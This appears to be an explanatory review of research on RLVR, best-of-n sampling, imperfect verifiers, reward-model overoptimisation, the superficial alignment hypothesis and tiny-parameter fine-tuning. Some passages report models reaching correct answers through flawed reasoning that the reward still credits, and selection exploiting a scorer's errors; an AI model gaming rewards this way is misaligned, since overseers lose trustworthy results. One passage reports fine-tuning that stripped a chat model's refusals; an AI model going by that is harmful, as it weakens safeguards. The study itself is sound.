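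They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by RLVR, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data cutoff. The two models differed little on two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

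Some of the base model's successes do look undeserved. On a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, it assumed the rhombus was a square, placed the intersection of the diagonals on the curve instead of at the origin, where the question put it, and still got the correct answer, 480. On a tetrahedron problem, it set up a calculation with several wrong numbers, wrote "after calculating the values" without calculating any, and gave the correct answer, 104. That looks more like a remembered answer than a lucky guess, since the competition took place before the model's release.

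RLVR doesn't stop models from reaching correct answers through flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The reward depends only on the answer, so a flawed solution that ends correctly gets the same reward as a sound one.

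The main weakness of CoT-Pass@K is the judge. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of solutions, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, check each one three times. They reported results under three rules, requiring at least one, most or all of the checks to pass. They argue that requiring all three makes false approvals rare. If each check wrongly approved 20% of flawed solutions and the errors were independent, only 0.8% would pass all three. But the same model does every check, and if it wrongly approves a solution once, it will often do so again. Even different judges share errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were approved by at least six of eight model judges.

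A consistent bias would be more serious than random error. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as faults, so a base model that solves a problem correctly but tersely may lose credit that a trained model earns by writing everything out, which could account for some of the measured gap. Wen and colleagues read some difficult cases themselves, but they focused on those where the base model had reached a right answer by bad reasoning, and these cases can't be used to estimate how often the judge rejected good reasoning. Yue and colleagues, whose 2025 study Wen's team was answering, had also checked some base-model reasoning by hand. The trained model's lead on AIME held under all three rules, so random judging errors are unlikely to explain it, but the main comparison covers only one pair of models.

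### Choosing one answer

Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer. In most real uses a program has to submit one answer, and best-of-n is the general name for drawing n answers and submitting the one that a scoring rule prefers. Its success rate is a product:

success = chance that a correct answer is among the n × chance that the rule picks a correct one, if there is one

Coverage is therefore the upper limit on the success rate after selection. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between the two the "generation-verification gap".

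Iyengar derives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Let τ be the chance that it accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each sample is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the program submits a random accepted answer, and none when the verifier rejects everything, then:

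success after n samples = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so success can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, this ceiling is 67% for a problem with p = 0.1. For a problem with p = 0.01 it is only 15%, because wrong answers are so common that they make up most of those accepted. A thousand samples would give almost 100% coverage of both problems. An imperfect verifier therefore does worst on the problems that become solvable only with repeated sampling.

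#### Unit tests

A proof checker accepts only correct formal proofs, but unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, can miss bugs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) ran a much more thorough set of tests on programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the thorough ones. For some models, accuracy among programs that had passed the original tests was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of samples could let them match GPT-4o's accuracy.

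Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false positives, since a hidden bug can do more harm than having no program. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free. When the penalty for a bug was larger than the benefit of a correct program, the best number for a weak model was sometimes zero.

Faulty tests also distort coverage, because on programming benchmarks the tests decide what counts as solved. If each wrong program had an independent 1% chance of passing, then after 250 attempts, 92% of the problems the model can't solve at all would count as solved. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 competitive programming problems on solutions known to be correct, and for 35 of the problems at least one solution failed. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results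 for the same program, though leaving those problems out made little difference to the results.

#### Majority vote and reward models

When answers are short enough to compare, a program can submit the most common one without a verifier. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. More samples therefore help if that answer is correct, even at 30% against several wrong answers at 20% each, but they make the vote more reliably wrong if it isn't. Voting also can't select a correct answer so rare that it first appears on the 5,000th attempt.

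A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and it gives each response a score. It can in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but in Brown and colleagues' tests it did little better than majority vote. Both methods, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores, levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples on competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose by more than 15 points, while none of the three methods gained as much as a point.

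| Model, test and samples | One attempt | Selection rule | After selection | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, HumanEval, 100 | 37.7% | Highest average log-probability per token | 44.5% | 77.5% | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH, 100 | 27% | The vote or reward-model method that gained most | 40.5% | 82.9% | Brown and colleagues; Iyengar for one attempt |
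| Same model and test, 10,000 | 27% | Same method | 41.4% | 98.4% | Same |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite, 250 | 15.9% | Unit tests | 56% | 56% | Brown and colleagues |

Codex-S is a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. The selection rule in its row uses only the model's own probabilities. In the last row, selection necessarily equals coverage because the same tests were used to choose the answer and to grade it. A programmer with a new bug and no such tests would do worse.

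Asking several model judges, or one judge several times, doesn't always help. Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote lowers the ceiling on success if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened with real judges on MATH-500, where most of them accept many of the same wrong answers, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Over-optimising an imperfect scorer

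When a scorer such as a reward model picks the best of n answers, results can get worse as n grows, not just level off. The submitted answer is the one with the highest score, and it may have that score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. A larger n makes both kinds of answer more likely to appear among the samples.

To study this, researchers plot quality against how far best-of-n moves the distribution of outputs away from the original model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank the model's possible outputs by score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a uniformly distributed u, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The average of log u for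 the best draw is −1/n, so the average logarithm of that density is:

log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm). It grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

Many papers treat this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation treats the outputs as a continuum, so no two draws are ever the same. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. At n = 16, the formula overstates this divergence by more than a nat. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, because each one is very improbable. Beirami and colleagues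 also proved that the scorer will rate the best-of-n answer above a fresh single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people, used its preferences to train smaller reward models, and chose answers with the smaller ones. With d for the square root of the divergence, the large model's score for the chosen answers followed:

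R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Quality rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, even as the smaller model's scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models led to higher peak quality.

Random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing the highest-scoring answers would partly select for noise, but quality would still rise. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as a type of answer that the smaller model consistently scores too high and that only a wide search finds. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does for a similar improvement,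 so the divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and tests it with newer models and up to 8,192 samples. In its theory, the largest possible gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the divergence allowed. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimisation gets nothing more from the data and risks exploiting the scorer's errors. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The measured peaks fit this curve well, though for the smallest scorer log M fits about equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). With either curve, drawing more samples soon stops helping unless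 the scorer improves.

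## Does alignment training teach anything beyond style and format?

Repeated sampling and selection leave a model's weights unchanged, but developers who want a useful assistant change them through post-training, which they usually call alignment. It consists of SFT on example conversations, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a reward model scores highly. The resulting chat model seems far more capable than its base model. Some of the difference may be new ability, and some may be ability the base model already had, presented in a more useful format.

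### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. A base model can continue a question as a forum thread, a list of exercises or a helpful reply, and alignment makes it write the helpful reply.

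The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and skills, and that alignment selects among kinds of text the model could already write. Zhou and colleagues add a corollary, that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. Some of these claims could be true and others false. A model might learn no new facts in post-training but still get better at arithmetic, in which case the claim about knowledge would be true and the claim about skills false. Or it might already be able to do arithmetic but need thousands of examples before it does so reliably, in which case the claim about skills would be true and the corollary false.

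To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from web communities, mostly Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the questions as much as they could but kept the answers in one helpful style. Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with the leading chatbots of April 2023 on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

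The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57%. The test prompts were also fairly close to the training data. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these members had been in contact with the people who wrote the training examples.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, and in ten longer conversations 15 of its 42 replies failed to do what the user asked. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model, LLaMA. Only 1 of the new model's 46 replies failed, and the share they graded excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so LLaMA must have had most of that ability already.

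### What a preference test can show

For many of LIMA's prompts, such as a request for parenting advice or a comedy sketch, human preference is close to the right measure of quality. A preference test can also show that an ability exists. If a model writes a good short story after fine-tuning on 1,000 varied examples, pretraining probably supplied most of the skill. But a preference test is a poor way to show that no ability is missing, because readers won't notice that a fluent solution is wrong unless they check the working.

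Human raters often don't check whether an answer is correct. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that preference scores give too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency, and that annotators prefer assertive answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that crowd workers often rated open models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT as highly as ChatGPT itself. But more imitation data barely improved these models' benchmark scores and sometimes lowered them, while a larger base model improved them. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning. It also means that a rating close to ChatGPT's is weak evidence of similar ability.

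In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) give an extreme example of a judge preferring the less accurate model. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version 46.5%. When GPT-4o was asked to choose the better answer to each problem, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24%.

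Style doesn't always decide which model the judge prefers. On questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o mostly chose the more accurate model. Human judges might also have noticed more of the wrong sums than GPT-4o did, although in Zhou and colleagues' study GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers nearly as often as the workers agreed with one another (78% against 82%).

### How few tokens alignment changes

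Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how alignment affects individual tokens. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, and recorded where the base model ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

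Across three pairs of base and aligned models, only about 5% to 8% of the aligned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices. Many of these were words like "However", "Here" and "cannot", which organise an answer or begin a refusal. The two models in each pair differed most at the start of an answer and mostly agreed on the words that carried the facts. In one answer, the base model supplied "Chihuahua" by itself once the text began "Thank you for asking! The".

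Changing a small share of tokens can still change an answer a lot. If 7% of the tokens in a 200-token answer are unlikely under the base model, the base model would probably have written something different at about 14 points, but the comparison continues from the chat model's token each time. Similarly, a chess master might agree with a beginner's first choice on nine moves out of ten and still win every game because of the tenth. So the comparison shows where the two models differ, but not how much the differences matter.

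### How far a fixed prompt can go

In Lin and colleagues' second test, the base model writes the whole answer. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example questions with carefully styled answers. It stays the same for every question. GPT models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for its chat version. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, above the 4.44 of Mistral's own fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues note that open models, including those with URIAL, remained weak at mathematics and coding, which may still need fine-tuning.

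URIAL did less well on MT-Bench, an established test made up of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, against 8.74 for the official chat version, and GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 against 8.99. The GPT-4 gap was one point on the first turn and four on the second. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, so part of the problem is again that the prompt doesn't show the format the test requires. With two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its chat version's 7.73.

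Zhao and colleagues also found that the prompt contributed less than it had seemed to. With URIAL's decoding settings (greedy, with a penalty for repetition), Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with them. Adding high-quality examples helped, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30. When they used the same good examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second.

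If a prompted base model falls short of the chat model, alignment may have taught the chat model something, or the prompt may not have made the task clear. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tried more informative prompts, with better-chosen examples and hints about the answer's content. Llama 2 and Mistral base models then wrote answers about as similar to a chat model's as chat models' answers are to each other. Lake and colleagues take this as further support for the hypothesis. But the hints supply part of the answer, so under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, such a prompt may not count as a reasonable test of what the model possesses.

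Lake and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on hints. On open-ended questions, Llama 2's chat version wrote 552 words on average and the base model wrote 149. The researchers drew five base-model answers to each question and looked for information missing from the chat answer. Most of what they found was unhelpful. After alignment, the model seems to put into one long answer the useful information that the base model spreads over several attempts. The comparison left out coding questions, so it is little evidence about tasks with a single right answer.

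### Mathematics scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that most of the evidence for the hypothesis came from chat. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of one task at a time, covering school mathematics, coding, instruction following and two-step factual questions. Scores rose roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

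Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. The law must fail eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. But the scores here didn't plateau as they had for Zhou and colleagues, who saw ChatGPT's ratings of answers stay flat over a sixteenfold increase in data. The trend was similar on GSM1k, a private set of problems like those in GSM8K, so leaked test questions probably don't explain it.

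To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors fell further with 1,000 examples and again with the full training set. The researchers also report that total errors correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 in mathematics) than with formatting errors (0.93). This adds little, because the correlation rests on four levels of training and the total already includes the reasoning errors.

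### Adding new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about knowledge with 100 news events from after March 2023, where Llama-3 8B's training data ends. They wrote two questions about each event. One asked for the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father (Billy Ray Cyrus). They fine-tuned the base model on the direct questions and their answers, and its accuracy on these rose from 8% to 65%. Its accuracy on the two-step questions, which it had not trained on, rose from 12% to 37%.

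So fine-tuning can add knowledge, which isn't surprising because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. But a hundred facts don't contradict the claim that a model learns *almost* all of its knowledge in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned a second copy of the model, first on older two-step questions and then on the events. This copy reached 55% on the new two-step questions. When the prompt stated the event instead, this copy scored 71% and the base model scored 34%.

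Part of that difference must be format, because the base model answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly with the event in its prompt, even though it surely could copy a name from a few lines above. A fairer comparison is a base model trained on the direct questions and given the event in its prompt. It answered every direct question correctly but only 51% of the two-step ones. That is still 20 points below the copy with practice at two-step questions, and missing facts can't explain the gap.

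### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's transformer layers first turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, h = f(x). A final matrix W, the output layer, converts h into a raw score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's transformer layers and trained only a correction to the matrix:

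scores = (W + ΔW) · f(x)

Chen and colleagues chose ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's, measured by KL divergence. The patched model can pick different tokens, but it still processes the text exactly as the base model does. They call whatever this correction can capture "superficial knowledge".

The table gives their results as percentages, in the order base model / patched model / chat model. The TruthfulQA figures are the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, and the last column is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that received the worst possible harm score.

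| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 | 66 / 0 / 0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 | 80 / 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 | 92 / 12 / 6 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 | 29 / 0 / 0 |

The patch was enough, or nearly enough, to stop the harmful answers. On GSM8K, it recovered 25% to 62% of the chat model's gain. In a problem about the total cost of some pastries, the patched LLaMA2 model set out the steps neatly and calculated each part correctly, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total of $694.

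TruthfulQA falls in between, with 67% to 94% of the gain recovered. The test had only 100 questions, so the two-point difference for LLaMA2-7B is too small to be meaningful, though the chat model was ahead in all four cases. *TruthfulQA* (2021) also isn't a straightforward test of knowledge, because it targets falsehoods that models pick up by imitating people. Larger models did worse in its original experiments. A base model that repeats a popular myth may be predicting what people would write, and a change of style could be enough to stop it.

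Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of LLaMA2-7B on a small dataset that earlier researchers had used to break its safety training, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 96%. Adding a patch to the final token scores brought the rate down to 8%, with little loss of general knowledge. Since a little fine-tuning removed the model's refusals and a patch restored most of them, the original safety training probably left the underlying ability to give harmful answers intact.

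### Does slow improvement prove new ability?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a skill may already exist and still take many examples to bring out. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 15% of attempts, and fine-tuning gradually raises this to 47%. This is sharpening, because the base model would already have solved almost every problem at least once in 50 attempts. Now suppose the base model always solves 15 of the problems and never the other 85, and fine-tuning gradually adds 32 more. Accuracy again rises from 15% to 47%, but this is expansion, because the model now solves problems it never solved before. A curve of accuracy against training examples looks the same in both cases.

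These numbers are close to the 14.7% and 46.5% that Raghavendra and colleagues measured on GSM8K. One could tell the two cases apart from the base model's coverage at a stated sampling budget, but not from their accuracy figures. The 14.7% may also be a poor estimate of what Llama-3 could do before training on mathematics. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on LIMA's examples, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 22.4% to 1.4%.

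The reply shows that slow improvement doesn't prove a new ability, but it doesn't show that the ability was there all along. If every later improvement counts as elicitation, no result could contradict the theory. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, comes close to treating all improvement this way. It calls the hypothesis wrong because post-training does far more than change style, but it also describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model. It compares this to a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis all season and still gains a lot of speed through aerodynamics.

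Interconnects concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. That assumption is probably right for school mathematics, but it would be much less safe for a skill that few people have written about.

### Undefined words

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the dispute to terms that Zhou and colleagues never defined, including "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats". Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should *saturate* performance, meaning that more would add almost nothing, but Zhou and colleagues had written only that a small set could "sufficiently" tune a model. The power law refutes the stronger claim, but it can't refute the weaker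 one until somebody specifies what score is sufficient.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar objection to the output-layer study. They see no reason to call only linear corrections superficial. In their tests on Olmo3-7B, other ways of adapting the model reached higher scores while adding less information. They would replace the original wording with a measure of the length of the shortest program that can adapt the model to reach a given score.

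"Format" is just as unclear. Chen and colleagues' patch mostly changed how answers were laid out, for instance by starting with "To find the total cost" instead of a heading, yet it nearly quadrupled LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K. Writing out the steps is a matter of format, but it also gives the model intermediate results to work from. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their training answers, they found that acknowledging the question before answering it generally improved performance, and they suspected that this helped the model form a chain of thought.

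Whether a base model already had an ability depends on how capability is defined. The version of Llama-3 that reached 46.5% after training on 1,000 worked solutions is one example. By the standard of OpenAI's Codex study, which allows a little fine-tuning, the ability was there before training, provided the solutions taught nothing new, which is the point in dispute. By Greenblatt and colleagues' standard, the base model had the ability only if some reasonable prompt would have brought it out, and LIMA's examples don't show whether one would have.

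## How much information must training add to unlock a skill?

One way to avoid the arguments over "format" and "knowledge" is to count bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat anything that makes a model good at solving problems, whether a prompt, a set of examples or a change to the weights, as a computer program. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must come from somewhere else, most likely the model.

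### Task complexity

Take a task T, such as school mathematics problems with a rule for marking answers, and a target score δ, such as 90%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of the task at that score as the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches it:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Such a program would presumably be very long, since it has to understand English as well as do arithmetic. A second definition lets the program read a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

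C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest program that scores 90% on a task is a billion bits long without the model and 5,000 bits long with it. The model then contains almost all the information needed. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high C(T, δ), the shortest length without the model, but a low C(T, δ | θ), the shortest length with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how low C(T, δ | θ) must be, so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

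No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so researchers can only measure upper bounds. If a 5,000-bit program scores 90%, then C(T, 90% | θ) is at most 5,000 bits, but a shorter program may exist. C(T, δ) is even harder to bound usefully, because that would require a good program written without any pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two to judge whether releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier, but this use is limited because the difference remains unmeasured.

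### How prompts, examples and weights become programs

Each program in their experiments is a Python script plus whatever data it needs. Software libraries are free, as the model is.

- For a prompt, the script contains the compressed text and puts it before every question.
- For examples, the script contains the compressed training data, fine-tunes the model on it, and then answers the questions.
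- For a change to the weights, the script contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it adds to the model's own, usually at 16 bits each.

The script uses the model itself to compress text to about −log₂ p(text) bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. This is the pretraining loss in different units, so examples to which the model already assigns high probability take up very little space.

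The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter, in which B has one column and A has one row, contains only 8,192. Even so, the longest useful programs were adapters. Prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, and fine-tuning on a subset of examples scored best at intermediate lengths.

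### Results for SmolLM3 and Olmo3

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion), mostly at the end of the first stage of pretraining. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts. If this one was too, its content took up about 650 bits, since the script for prompting takes up 3,704. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

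They then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). SmolLM3's best pretrained score was 58.4%, which took a program of 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, SmolLM3's best score was 82.8%. For both post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference to the score.

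The drop from gigabytes to a kilobyte is less dramatic than it looks, because the gigabyte figure is a loose upper bound. The longest program is a complete fine-tuned copy of SmolLM3, whose roughly 3 billion weights fill 6.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The mathematics dataset used to fine-tune it compresses to about 30 million bits, less than 4 megabytes. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the same training exactly would produce the same copy, so the true complexity must be at least a thousand times lower than the measured bound.

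Vergara-Browne and colleagues also note that the post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and for their instruction-following test. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, none of which count towards the 10,000 bits, because their effect is already part of θ. A short program for a post-trained model therefore shows that the skill is easy to reach from that checkpoint, but not how much post-training contributed to it.

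### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the update itself far smaller. Rank-1 LoRA still trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, TinyLoRA, reduces this in four steps:

1. Factorise each frozen weight matrix by singular value decomposition, which splits it into directions ordered by strength, and keep the strongest r of them: W ≈ UΣVᵀ. The main experiments used r = 2.
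2. Add a small r × r matrix R that recombines these directions: W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains R directly.
3. Replace R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ, and train only the weights v.
4. Use the same v for many of the model's matrices, or for all of them. In the extreme case, the whole update is one number.

Trained on GSM8K with GRPO, the algorithm used in many of the RLVR studies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% with only 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and 95% with 120. SFT reached only 83% and 84% at the same sizes, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

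Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an instruction-tuned model, not a base model. It had already been through extensive post-training, so the 26 bytes measure the information added to make it slightly better.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The paper's text gives an untrained score of 76%, but its main table gives 88.2%. If 76% is right, training 13 numbers added 15 points, but if 88.2% is right, there was little left to gain. The table's untrained scores, and its scores for training all the weights, come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained base models, so 88.2% may be the score of Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning.

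Harder tests are more informative. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult competition problems.

| Starting model | Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 37.1 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
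| | All (7.6 billion) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 37.2 |
| | 196 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 26.5 | 20.0 | 43.7 |
| | 392 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 52.8 |
| | All (7.6 billion) | 90.2 | 80.2 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 59.5 |

For the instruction-tuned model, training 13 parameters recovered on average about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, and training 196 recovered 87%, if the table's baselines are right. On Minerva, training 13 parameters did almost nothing. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed more parameters, since training 196 recovered only 29% of its average gain and did not improve its MATH-500 score.

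Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to their best scores. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, a serious possibility given the evidence of contamination in Qwen2.5. Still, the general pattern extends beyond TinyLoRA. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, across several model families and kinds of task. Recovering 95% of the gain took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

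### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between RL and SFT by what each method has to store. An SFT example is a complete solution, and the loss covers every token, including the writer's choice of words. The loss doesn't distinguish the features that made the solution correct, so irrelevant detail uses up the capacity of a small update. In RL, the only useful information is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempt if attempts are graded pass or fail. Over many attempts, features that help the model succeed consistently correlate with reward, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out.

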